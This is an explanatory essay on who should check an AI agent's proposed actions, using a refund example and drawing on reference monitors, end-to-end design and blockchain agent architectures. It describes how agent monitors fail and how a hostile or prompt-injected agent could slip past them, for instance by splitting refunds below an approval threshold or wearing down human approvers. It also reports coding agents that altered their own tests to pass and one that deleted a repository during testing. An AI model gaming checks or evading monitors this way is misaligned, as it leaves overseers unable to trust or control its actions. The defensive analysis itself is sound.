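# Who should check an agent's proposed action: the agent that proposes it or the party that relies on it

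## What it means to check an action before it runs

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so its output can change things outside the conversation, for example by running commands, editing databases, sending mail or moving money. Many agents now work in teams, where one proposes an action and another carries it out. To check an action is to work out what it would do before it runs and decide whether to allow it. Operating systems have checked programs' requests in roughly this way for decades, and the people who build agents have inherited both the methods and the arguments about them. Most of those arguments are about who should do the checking: the agent that proposes the action, the party that relies on it, or somebody else.

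*Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal. It reports that many production systems have a second language model review each command before it runs, while others enforce explicit rules in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment around the agent. The stakes are highest when nobody can undo the result. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys 317 works on agents that transact on public ledgers, where a completed payment is final, and argues that these systems require thorough simulation and validation before execution.

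### One refund, and the terms it needs

Agent A handles customer service for a shop, and agent B controls the shop's payments. A asks B to refund 120 dollars on order 81. A adds that a manager approved the refund and that the customer returned the order. The example adapts one from Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, a proposal for messages between agents that carry their own evidence. (Ghosh's agent claims an approval, a passed software test and a fetched order record; the returned parcel is a substitution.)

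A is the **producer**, the agent that proposes the action. The term also covers the software A's operator controls, because a fault or an intruder in that software can change the message as easily as a fault in the model can. B is the **consumer**, the party that executes the action or bears its effects, and so relies on the check. Here B executes the refund, and the shop behind B loses the money if the refund is wrong.

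**Simulation** means using a copy or model of the world to work out what an action would do before anyone carries it out. Suppose the customer paid 150 dollars for order 81 and has already been refunded 50 dollars. On a copy of the shop's ledger, the refund takes 120 dollars from the account and raises the total refunded from 50 to 170. **Validation** means deciding whether the predicted effects satisfy a stated rule. If the rule is that refunds on an order may not exceed what the customer paid, B should refuse because 170 is more than 150.

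The two steps can fail in different ways. If the copy of the ledger is a day old and lacks the earlier refund, the simulation predicts a total of 120, and a sound rule allows the payment. If the copy is current but the rule caps each refund at 150 without limiting the total, the prediction is correct but the rule still allows the payment. Both errors are **misses**, meaning that the check accepts a bad action. A **false rejection** occurs when the check refuses a good action. For example, if the ledger still shows a refund that the bank has since reversed, B turns away a customer to whom the shop owes the money.

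Either error is easy to eliminate alone; B could avoid every miss by refusing every refund. Keeping both low is harder because the check rarely has all the facts that determine the right answer. *Kairos* (2026), another design for monitoring agents, explains that a monitor can only approximate where the data behind an action came from, and that nobody can write down in advance everything the user intends. A monitor limited to yes or no then has to lean towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

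Some actions are harder to simulate than others. A refund is easy to simulate because the request specifies the amount and the order, and the payment system has one well-understood effect on the ledger. A terminal command is harder because it may start a script that downloads and runs another script. *Tether* points out that earlier monitors assume agents act through structured calls with known effects and explicit targets, but terminal commands don't guarantee either.

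### Who sent it, what it would do, and whether the rules permit it

B can ask who sent the message, what the refund would do, and whether the shop's rules permit it. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Existing technology is best at verifying identity. The common protocols for agent messages run over authenticated channels, and B can use a digital signature to confirm that the request came from A and that nobody altered it on the way. But B's doubt is about A itself, and as Ghosh observes, an agent can sign a lie with its own key. After verifying the sender, B knows whom to blame and perhaps which limits apply, but still doesn't know whether the parcel ever came back.

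The simulation predicts only the refund's effects, which are that 120 dollars would leave the account and the running total would be 170. The ledger can't show whether a manager approved the refund, because the approval happened elsewhere. The rule may well depend on that approval, so validation needs both predicted effects, which B can compute, and facts about the past, which in this example B has only from A.

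Even "permitted" covers several things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, describes safe delegation as a chain. The agent must interpret the request correctly, the person making it must have the authority to do so, and the rules must permit each action under current conditions. The environment must then behave as assumed, someone must observe the result and its side effects, and failures must trigger recovery. A could have a genuine approval and a genuine return and still have misheard the customer, who wanted a refund on order 18. The review also notes that a fluent explanation from the agent doesn't verify any part of this chain.

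### Mistaken producers and hostile ones

A **buggy producer** makes mistakes but does not choose them to defeat the check. An **adversarial producer** chooses its proposals and reports to get a bad action past the check, whether by its own design or because someone has taken it over. Someone may be able to take over a language-model agent with text alone, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer types an instruction into the comment box of a return form, the model reads it with the rest of its input, and A asks for a refund that nobody at the shop wanted.

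Suppose A checks its own draft message by looking up order 81, recomputing the amount and comparing it with the amount in the draft. This check is useful for catching a slip, such as writing 1,200 for 120, but a hostile A can make the figures agree because it writes both.

A check outside A's control can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it catches 99 of every 100 errors that occur in ordinary use. A buggy A gets one bad refund in a hundred past it, but a hostile A that finds the remaining gap can use it every time. For example, if only refunds above 100 dollars need a manager's approval, a buggy A will seldom split 120 dollars into two requests for 60 by accident, while a hostile A will do it as soon as it learns the rule. Error rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how a check performs under attack.

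Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, WEP, used a check that worked well against random noise but not against an attacker. WEP attached to each message *M* a checksum *c*(*M*), a short number computed from the message, and encrypted both by combining them bit by bit with a secret stream, using exclusive-or (⊕). The receiver decrypted the packet, recomputed the checksum and accepted the message if the two values matched. But the checksum is linear, so *c*(*M* ⊕ *D*) = *c*(*M*) ⊕ *c*(*D*) for any change *D*. An attacker can therefore combine *D* with the encrypted message and *c*(*D*) with the encrypted checksum. The receiver then decrypts *M* ⊕ *D* with a matching checksum and accepts it. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original message. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, traced flaws of this kind to the misuse of cryptographic building blocks.

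Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, found that the designers of commercial operating systems had assumed a benign setting. Their controls contained accidents and errors, but a malicious programmer could get around them.

B often cannot tell whether A is making a mistake or is under an attacker's control. "A manager approved this" reads the same whether A hallucinated the approval or an attacker dictated it, and an attacker can take control of A halfway through a task through a document A reads. Ghosh assumes an adversary with full control of the sending agent and treats a hallucinating model as one case of this. That assumption is safe, but it requires more of every honest producer than a check designed only to catch mistakes would.

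### Four places to put the check

For the refund, the options are these.

- **The producer checks and reports.** A runs the simulation, applies the rule and sends B the verdict along with the request.
- **The consumer re-executes.** B runs the simulation again on its own copy of the ledger and applies the rule itself.
- **The producer supplies evidence that the consumer checks.** A attaches something B can test without trusting A, such as a mathematical proof that the action is safe (the idea behind proof-carrying code) or a signed record of the manager's approval.
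- **A third party checks or can challenge.** Someone other than A and B vets the refund before B pays, or has a period in which to dispute it.

All four placements have working examples. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a nearly pure case of the producer's own check, in which the agent itself calls the toolkit after choosing an action and before taking it. Real systems also mix placements. For example, B might accept A's arithmetic but insist on a signed approval.

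Two older ideas are relevant to the choice, one from work on networks that lose data and the other from work on computers with hostile users.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked which part of a networked system should guard against errors. They argued that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with information available to the applications at the ends of the connection. The network therefore cannot provide these functions by itself, and a partial version inside the network is useful only for improving performance.

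Their main example is a careful file transfer from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and hands it to the network in packets. The network carries the packets to B, which writes them to its own disk. The disk may return bad data, the software on either machine may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or its memory may glitch, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash partway. They prefer a single check at the end to protecting each step separately. A stores a checksum with the file. After the transfer, B reads the copy back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which compares the two values. If they match, the transfer counts as done. If not, A tries again.

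A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of those threats. The application would still need its final comparison to deal with the rest. Once it has that comparison, making the network more reliable affects how often A must retry, but not whether the result is correct.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the machines that join one local network to the next. Programmers relied on these intermediate checks, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million it passed. Over time, it corrupted source files of an operating system, even though every hop had passed its check. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

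The refund request also passes through several hops. A's operator may check that it is well formed, the message system may check the signature, and B's inbox may confirm delivery. All these checks can pass for a refund the shop should not pay. The argument supports a check close to the effect, by a party that knows what a correct refund is. A's own check is still useful. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, independently, a file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37 percent of the time and a file of 500 packets less than 1 percent, so some effort to reduce losses inside the network saves many retries. Similarly, A's check can spare B many requests that B would refuse, though B cannot treat that check as the guarantee.

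The end-to-end argument does not specify where the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues call it a guideline, not an absolute rule, and show that the answer depends on the application. In a live phone call, a listener who misses a word can ask for it again, so the network should not delay the speech to repair it. Someone listening to a recorded message cannot ask, so the repair is worth the delay. In the refund example, it is not obvious that A and B are the ends, since one acts for a customer and the other for a shop.

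*The end-to-end argument and application design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) points out that the file transfer works because both ends want it to work. If one computer deliberately corrupts the file and returns the checksum of the correct version, the comparison may detect nothing. The paper proposes replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", which means placing the function wherever the people it serves can trust someone to perform it properly. That may be the receiver's machine, a mail filter in the middle of the network, or a third party that both sides accept, such as a credit-card company. In the refund example, this is a reason not to rely on A when A may be hostile, but it doesn't settle whether B or an outsider should do the checking.

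### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's report addressed the danger that a malicious user, though authorized to use the machine, would write programs to reach data he was not cleared for. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

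Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet the requirement that the check always run. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that confinement whenever its supervisor ran on the user's behalf. Even if the supervisor counts as the monitor, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely.

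Each requirement limits where B's check can go or what it can contain. The check must be tamper-proof, so it can't sit anywhere that A or A's operator can alter, including inside a producer that may be hostile. It must always be invoked, so it should sit close to the payment itself, because A can bypass B if A also holds a password for the card processor. Current agent software has the same gap. According to *Kairos*, monitors placed where an agent calls its tools see only the actions the agent declares, so *Kairos* watches all traffic in and out of the agent's environment. The check must also be small enough to test completely. That is hard to reconcile with the common practice of having a second language model review each command, since nobody knows how to test such a model completely. The size requirement also limits how elaborate a simulation the monitor can contain.

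Anderson's concept excludes user identification, physical security and the protection of communication lines, and it takes the list of permissions from an outside authority. It also needs little simulation, because the effect of reading a file is clear from the request, whereas the effect of a refund depends on the ledger.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a reference monitor for the tool calls of language-model agents and describe what it cannot guarantee. In their test case, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice, once, at the address in a company directory. The monitor's core has machine-checked proofs, and it blocks a second send or a different recipient even if the agent deliberately tries. It cannot enforce a rule that the application's developers forgot to write. If an attacker has changed the directory, the monitor sends the report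 to the wrong address. Where the policy requires human approval, the monitor confirms that the approval exists and uses it up, but does not check whether the reviewer was right to give it. A monitor of this kind in front of B's payments could confirm that a manager had approved 120 dollars on order 81, but B could still pay for a parcel that was never returned.

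## Listing what each placement requires you to trust

The **trusted base** of a check is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the verdict to be right. If B stops taking A's word about order 81 and reads the ledger itself, the trusted base no longer includes A, but it now includes B's copy of the ledger and the code that reads it. Every placement requires trusting something, so a designer should begin by listing what each placement's trusted base contains. It helps to split the check into five parts and ask who supplies each.

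### The five parts of a check

For the refund of 120 dollars, the parts are these.

- **The proposal as it will be executed.** This is the exact instruction that reaches the card processor, which may differ from the message B read.
- **The state of the world.** This includes the ledger entries for order 81, and also the manager's approval and the returned parcel, which the ledger doesn't show.
- **The model that predicts effects.** Here it is a few lines of code that take 120 dollars from the account and add 120 to the 50 already refunded.
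- **The rule.** Refunds on an order may not exceed what the customer paid.
- **The delivery of the verdict.** The answer has to reach whatever sends the money, before the money goes and attached to the right refund, and no money may go without it.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. Algithami describes an attack on the proposal alone. The owner of a blockchain wallet, which holds a secret key and signs transactions with it, sees a preview of a currency swap and approves it. Before the wallet signs, malicious software adds a second instruction that lets an attacker take the owner's assets later. The owner may have had current data, an accurate simulation of the swap and a sensible rule.

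Companies also sell the parts separately. Tenderly, a service for blockchain developers, runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the chain and returns the predicted effects, but it has no power to stop the transaction. Turnkey keeps its clients' signing keys in isolated hardware and can refuse to sign a transaction that breaks a client's rules, but Algithami's comparison of 20 systems records no simulation in it. A client who buys both still has to make sure that the transaction Turnkey signs is the one Tenderly simulated. (The comparison draws on public documentation, and a listed feature may still be insecure.)

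In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) built software that a shop uses to decide what AI agents may do there, then disabled five safeguards one at a time. One version no longer compared an earlier decision with current prices and stock. Another no longer compared the decision with the live request, so the proposal could change after the decision was made. Each disabled version produced the unsafe result that Sfiris had predicted, and the intact version did not when given the same failure. The cases were synthetic, and Sfiris chose both the safeguards and the failures. The test therefore shows that the safeguards can fail separately, but not how often they do.

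### Four placements and three kinds of producer

The table lists the conditions under which each placement produces a right verdict. A correct producer, in the second column, carries out every step without error on the information it has, but it can still propose a bad refund if that information is out of date. Every cell also assumes sound delivery, meaning that B pays exactly the refund that passed the check.

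| Placement | Correct producer | Buggy producer | Adversarial producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer checks and reports | A has B's current state and B's actual rule, and A's model is right. | The same, and the fault behind a bad proposal does not also spoil A's check. | No condition is enough, because A writes the verdict. |
| The consumer re-executes | B's state, model and rule are right, and any fact B takes from A is current. | The same, and A has made no mistake in those facts. | B's state, model and rule are right even for requests that A picks to defeat them, and B takes no deciding fact from A. |
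| The producer supplies evidence that the consumer checks | A can obtain the evidence, it covers the whole rule, and it is current. | The same, and B's test rejects faulty evidence. | The same, and B's test also rejects forged or reused evidence. Whoever signed a record was honest and still controls the signing key. |
| A third party checks or can challenge | The third party's state, model and rule are right. | The same, and it does not copy A's mistake by using A's data. | The same even for requests that A picks, and A has not bribed, taken over or impersonated the third party. If it can only challenge, it must act while B can still stop or reverse the payment. |

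When the producer checks its own proposal, it can apply an outdated rule even if it has no bugs. If the shop cut its refund window from 60 days to 30 this morning, A will still apply 60. If a bug makes A record order 18 as 81, its check will also look up order 81, find a payment and a suitable amount, and pass the proposal.

The flat "no" for an adversarial A may be too strong if only the language model is hostile, because A's operator could put the check in a separate program that the model can't touch. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. Software between the agent's planner and the programs that carry out its calls records each call, so the record stays accurate even if an attacker has diverted the planning. This gives B no protection against a hostile operator,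 who controls the separate program as well. B should therefore treat such a check as a third party's if only the model is hostile, and as A's own if the operator is hostile.

With re-execution, B no longer has to trust A's arithmetic, but it may still have to trust A's claims. Suppose A asks for 80 dollars, which B's ledger allows, but invents the manager's approval that the rule requires. B still pays, even though its simulation is flawless. A hostile A can also exploit gaps in B's model. For example, if B's code leaves store credit out of the running total, A can ask for store credit first and then cash.

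Even a correct producer may be unable to supply **checkable evidence**, meaning evidence that B can test without trusting A. If the manager approved a refund by phone and signed nothing, A has no evidence to attach, and B refuses a valid refund. In return, many of a buggy A's mistakes lead to false rejections rather than false acceptances, because faulty evidence fails B's test. An adversarial A may reuse genuine evidence, such as presenting yesterday's approval to get a second payment today. An **attested record**, a signed record of an event written by a party other than the producer, also requires B to trust the signer, so it adds little if the manager signs every request that arrives.

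A third party that looks up the order in A's database will repeat A's mistake, however careful it is. A third party that can only challenge an action also needs enough time to do so before the action is final. Optimistic rollups, for example, are blockchain systems that process transactions off the main chain and post the results there, where they stand unless somebody disproves them. According to Algithami, disputes can typically be raised for seven days, and money leaving the rollup for the main chain usually has to wait until that period ends. A card refund that clears in seconds would go through before a challenger could stop it.

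### What each side alone can find out

In practice, the agent and the party relying on it hold different facts, although the table lists state and rules as if anyone could hold them. This difference is the strongest reason to think that neither side can do the whole check.

A talks with the customer, so A, unlike B, can compare the request with what the customer wanted. A also knows its own plan. The refund may be the first of two steps, followed by a charge for a cheaper replacement, but B sees only the refund. A could send B the whole plan, but producers sometimes have good reasons to keep plans private. Pending transactions on public blockchains are visible before they run, and Algithami describes traders who watch for a large purchase, buy just before it and sell just after, at the purchaser's expense. An agent that publishes its next three trades so that others can check them exposes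 itself to this practice.

B has its own current state and its own rules. Sfiris examined what each of the main protocols for agent shopping leaves for the shop to decide. One of them, the Agent Payments Protocol, lets an agent present a signed mandate from the buyer. The mandate can be genuine even if the item has sold out, the price has changed or the return policy no longer applies, so the shop must still decide whether it can act on a valid mandate given the current state of its business. B could publish all this to A, but A's copy would be out of date as soon as anything changed. A shop may also not want to publish its fraud limits, because a hostile A could use them to work out exactly how large a refund it can request without review.

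The combined effect of several requests is also hard to see from the producer's side. In a scenario from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent helps a military medical team arrange an evacuation flight. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list, which now includes a free-text note mentioning ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is admissible on its own, but a medical aircraft loses its protection if it carries ammunition, so a monitor needs a record of all four calls to refuse the last one.

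Kekatos and colleagues built three monitors to check places, the order of events and the content of text, and ran proposed calls on a copy of the simulated world before committing them. In their tests, which used simulated agents and missions, no attack succeeded and there were no false rejections when all three monitors were used. With only one or two, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. They report that the protection fails when the monitoring doesn't cover all of the agent's tools or when someone can forge the evidence.

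An honest agent could in principle review its own four calls. With several agents, no producer has the full sequence. Suppose A asks for 80 dollars on order 81 while C, an agent at the returns desk, also asks for 80. Each simulates its own request on a current copy of the ledger, gets 50 + 80 = 130, and correctly finds it below 150. If B pays both, the total is 210. Both requests come to B, so B can catch this if it processes them one at a time or reserves the money for the first before simulating the second.

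The strength of this argument depends on the rule. If B requires only that refunds never exceed payments, B can enforce that alone against any producer, because B holds every fact the rule uses. The consumer can't enforce a rule alone when it depends on something that happened elsewhere, such as an approval, or on someone's intention. Kekatos and colleagues encounter this limit with the ammunition flight. Whether the flight counts as perfidy, a war crime that involves deliberate deceit, depends on an intention that no monitor can establish, so their system refuses the crossing based on the observable facts.

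The gap is wider when the producer, A, is hostile. A is the party best placed to report what the customer wanted, and a hostile A will report whatever gets the refund approved. B needs to learn the customer's intention by a route that A doesn't control, such as a confirmation the customer signs on a phone, because neither a better simulation by B nor a more thorough check by A would fix the problem.

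### Who supplies the parts when agents use blockchains

Algithami's survey covers designs that divide the same five parts in very different ways, and sorts them into patterns by how much authority the agent has. In the most cautious pattern, the agent only reads and explains the chain, so there is no proposal to check. The designs below start with an unconstrained agent and then take parts away from it.

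**The agent does everything.** In 2023, developers connected versions of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model choose and carry out its own steps, to cryptocurrency tools. Algithami records no rule enforcement, preview or simulation in these projects. The agent chose the transaction, gathered the state, guessed the effect, applied whatever rule its instructions contained and had the transaction signed. Because the agent handled all five parts, instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page it read could influence any of them.

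**The agent simulates and the user signs.** A user might ask for the best low-risk return on $10,000 worth of a digital currency. The agent lists candidate investments, obtains quotes, runs each plan on a copy of the chain, scores the results and shows the user a preview of the best few. The user now applies the rule and gives the verdict by signing or declining. The proposal, the state and the model still come from the agent, usually with help from a remote data provider, which the user must also trust.

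Algithami says this pattern is only as strong as the clarity of the preview and the user's ability to judge it. That seems right for a buggy agent, but a hostile one is worse because it can write a clear preview of a different action. One remedy is to build the preview from the exact bytes the user will sign and show it on a separate device that the agent's software can't alter. The agent then can't change the proposal after the preview. If the wallet runs the simulation itself, the agent no longer controls the model either, and if the wallet also fetches its own data, the agent no longer controls the state. The user can still tire of checking, though. In another of the survey's scenarios, an attacker steers the agent into sending many harmless requests until people approve them without reading, and then sends one with a different destination address.

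**The wallet enforces limits.** Here the user's wallet is a program on the blockchain. The user sets limits once, such as spending at most 100 dollars a day, only through listed exchanges, until a certain date. The agent gets a temporary key that works only within those limits. The user no longer reads each request, because the wallet approves or rejects it by applying the user's limits to the request and the blockchain's record of earlier spending.

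Limits of this kind check the request and predict very little about its effects, so they mostly don't rely on the model. They can therefore miss harmful requests. In Algithami's example, a list may name a trusted program without naming which of its functions the agent may call, and one of those functions may hand out permissions. A hostile agent can also lose up to 100 dollars every day without breaking the rule. But the user knows the worst case without having to trust the agent, provided the limits match what the user meant.

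**A separate policy engine must simulate and approve each transaction.** Some agents need to trade too fast for a person to approve every transaction. Algithami proposes that a policy engine simulate each one on a copy of the chain, look for unexpected permissions and changes in assets, and compare the transaction with fixed limits and the agent's past behaviour. The agent then supplies only the proposal, while the policy engine supplies the state, the model and the rule.

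Anderson requires that the system always invoke the check. Whether this design meets that requirement depends on how the designer splits the signing key. Threshold signing divides a key into shares so that a set number of holders must cooperate to sign. Suppose the agent, the user's phone and the policy engine hold one share each and any two can sign. The survey mentions such a two-of-three scheme as a way to keep a wallet usable when one holder is offline. However, the agent and the phone can then sign without the policy engine, so its simulation can't stop a transaction that the user and the agent both approve. Requiring the engine's share in every signature makes its refusal binding, but the wallet then stops working whenever the engine does.

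**Several agents vote.** One agent proposes a transaction, others verify it, and another executes it if it gets enough votes. Each verifier may run its own simulation, so several agents control the state, the model and the rule. A program on the chain counts the votes and returns the verdict. No single agent can force a bad transaction through, but an attacker may be able to create several verifiers that only look independent.

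### Two proposed interfaces

Algithami proposes two standard documents to pass between these parties. The survey presents them as part of a research agenda rather than as standards already in use.

The **Transaction Intent Schema** is a fixed format in which the agent lists the assets, amounts, destination, limits and deadline of a proposed transaction. The simulator, the policy engine and the signer would accept only this form and ignore any free text around it. An agent under an attacker's influence could then no longer win approval by adding persuasive text, such as a claim that the policy engine had already approved the transaction. The parties can also compute a digest, a short fingerprint of the document, and refuse to continue if the digest of the document they are about to sign differs from the digest of the one in the preview.

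An evaluator examines the intent and issues a **Policy Decision Record** containing the verdict. The signing service verifies the record before releasing a signature. People can later use the record to find out why a transaction went through.

Of the five parts, the schema protects the proposal and the record protects the delivery. The other three, the state, the model and the rule, stay where the designer put them. A signer that verifies a record can confirm that the evaluator approved the proposal, but still has to trust that the evaluator had current data and a sound rule. *Agenra*'s monitor has the same limit when it checks that a human approved an action but not whether the approval was sound.

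The proposal also requires trusting whoever writes the transaction. The evaluator approves an intent, which describes an outcome, such as the user giving up 1,000 dollars for at least a stated amount of another currency. At that point, the transaction that will run may not exist yet. CoW Protocol, a trading system in the survey, reduces the trust required by enforcing the intent's limits at settlement. Firms compete to find the best way to carry out the trade, and a settlement is invalid if it gives the user less than the signed minimum. This protects the user only on the terms that the intent states.

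### Questions to answer before choosing a placement

1. Who turns the approved request into the instruction that runs, and who could change it on the way?
2. Which facts does the rule depend on, who holds each of them, and how old may each be?
3. Which of those facts reach the checker only through the producer? Could anyone else vouch for them?
4. What happens when a fact is missing? Kekatos and colleagues count a condition on a missing fact as false. A launch that requires clearance therefore fails if there is no clearance on record, but a ban on records outside a permitted area lets through a record with no known location. The wording of a rule can decide between a miss and a false rejection.
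5. Does the model cover every kind of action that the producer can request, including requests that someone has chosen to mislead it?
6. Who can change the rule, and can the producer read it?
7. Does the rule depend on what the principal wanted? If so, can the principal confirm it without going through the producer?
8. Who else can request actions on the same account, and who adds the requests up?
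9. Can the action run without the verdict, either because the producer has another key or because the system carries on when the checker is offline?
10. Is the worst producer you expect mistaken or hostile? If it is hostile, has the attacker taken over only the model, or also the operator's software around it?

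## Relying on the producer's own check

Checking the refund on order 81 takes the least work if A does it and B pays whatever A approves. This arrangement can't work if A is hostile, but many producers are honest, and it has advantages when A is one of them.

### What the producer's check is good for

A has the customer's request, and its check keeps some bad proposals from reaching B. A can also correct the mistakes it finds, whereas B can only refuse the proposal. If A calculates that refunding 120 dollars would bring the total refunded to 170, it can tell the customer that only 100 dollars is left to refund, then send B a proposal that B can accept.

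Letting an agent run and revise its work before submitting it can make a large difference. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models five attempts at each of 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. The share of DeepSeek V4 Flash's programs that were correct rose from 32.9 percent when it had to answer in one go to 65.9 percent when it could run and revise its code first. The other models gained less, and some did worse on particular tasks.

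Agents check their work less than they could when left to themselves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of building checks into the software around seven coding models. They found that agents ran a recognisable check after only 6 to 14 percent of their edits before editing again or stopping. A standing instruction to run the finished program, inspect the output and fix any defects raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on a set of command-line tasks and by 3.9 on a set of real software bugs, at almost no extra cost. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to keep working raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, but made runs roughly 50 to 75 percent more expensive. A separate reviewing model usually gained more for less money. These figures are averages, and individual models sometimes got worse.

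Testing is an action and can do damage. In one of these tasks, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a code repository that published its contents automatically. When told to test its work, the model deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that triggered publication, and the model failed the task despite rebuilding the repository. It passed when it wasn't told to test. A producer should therefore test on a copy where it can.

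### When the producer's check is enough

The relying party can reasonably rely on the agent's own check when four conditions all hold, each of which is easy to misjudge: a mistake would do little harm, someone could reverse it, the agent's operator has the same interests as the relying party, and somebody other than the agent would notice the mistake later.

The cost that matters is the total, because an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly. A wrong refund of 5 dollars is trivial, but an agent that handles ten thousand requests a week can make the same error in all of them, for a total of 50,000 dollars. B can limit the damage by enforcing a daily cap itself.

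Reversibility comes in degrees. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications, which marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In the shop, B can delete a draft refund and leave no trace. B can't take back a card refund, but it can compensate by charging the customer again, if the customer agrees. A completed payment on a public blockchain is irreversible. Even for reversible actions, the system doesn't close a task on the agent's word. A separate verifier first looks at the screen again, because being able to undo an action helps only if someone knows that it went wrong.

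If the shop runs both agents, A's operator gains nothing from a bad refund, which removes one motive for a false report. But the model's training may still have rewarded work that looked finished, and an outsider may take control of A through text it reads.

Checking for errors later helps only if the check doesn't depend on A. If the shop reviews its refunds every month against A's own log, the review will confirm whatever A believed. The shop will find the refund for a parcel that never came back if it uses the bank's statement and the warehouse's list of returned parcels instead.

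On these terms, A's check is enough for adding a label to an order or saving a draft reply. It may be enough for a small refund to a regular customer. It isn't enough for a large payment to a stranger who can disappear with the money.

### One misreading in both the action and its check

Hamdi and colleagues also examined why agents submit wrong programs after testing them, using all 249 programs that the agents had submitted as finished but that failed an independent evaluation. Three language models classified the faults in each agent's testing using the same list of definitions, and a fourth model settled the 145 cases where their labels differed. A program could receive several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

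| Fault in the agent's own check | Programs | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| The tests confirmed only general properties | 175 | 70.3% |
| The program and the reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after testing and submitted it unchecked | 15 | 6.0% |
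| The tests were too loose to detect real errors | 11 | 4.4% |

The 71 programs with a shared error show most clearly why more effort by the same agent may not help. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a program to compute the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misread one of the material parameters and used that misreading both in the program and in working out the expected answers for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

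A can make the same kind of mistake with a refund. Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, but A takes this to mean 30 days from delivery. A and its check will both calculate the same wrong deadline, so the check will pass. Twenty more tests could pass too if A derives every expected answer from its own reading of the rule. One worked example from the shop, with an order date and the correct deadline, could expose the mistake.

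The percentages in the table are not error rates, because Hamdi and colleagues classified only failures. Of the agents' 1,020 attempts, 94 ended without a submission that could be evaluated, 249 produced wrong programs, and 677 produced correct ones. The agents may have tested the correct programs just as narrowly, in which case narrow testing would be weak evidence that a program is wrong. The closest figure to an error rate in the study is the 27 percent of the 926 submitted programs that were wrong, and it applies only to these six models and 17 demanding tasks.

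### Testing only what the producer thought of

A producer that overlooks a case when it plans an action is likely to overlook it again when it plans the test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to compute how a solid object moves under changing loads and tested it only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed those tests but failed on a distorted shape. On a similar task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its equations had the expected symmetry and responded properly when the whole object moved without deforming, but many incorrect programs also have these properties. Similarly, a refund check that confirms only that the order exists and the amount is positive can pass an incorrect refund.

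Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. Each agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. The researchers keep a second set hidden. The hidden tests combine the features in ways that the specification already requires. Let *s*<sub>val</sub> be the share of visible tests that a program passes and *s*<sub>test</sub> the share of hidden tests it passes. The gap is

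Δ = *s*<sub>val</sub> − *s*<sub>test</sub>

Suppose A writes a program that calculates refunds. The visible tests cover partial refunds, discounts and store credit separately, and the program passes 19 of 20. The hidden tests include a partial refund on a discounted order paid for partly with store credit, and the program passes 12 of 20. Then Δ = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Anyone who saw only A's test report would overestimate the program's pass rate on the hidden tests by 35 percentage points.

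SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them could pass almost every visible test, so only the hidden scores separated good programs from bad ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), since some small tasks were hard and some large ones divided neatly into parts.

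In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping records and filtering the groups. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap (Δ) of 0.65. It failed when a query combined the features, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in.

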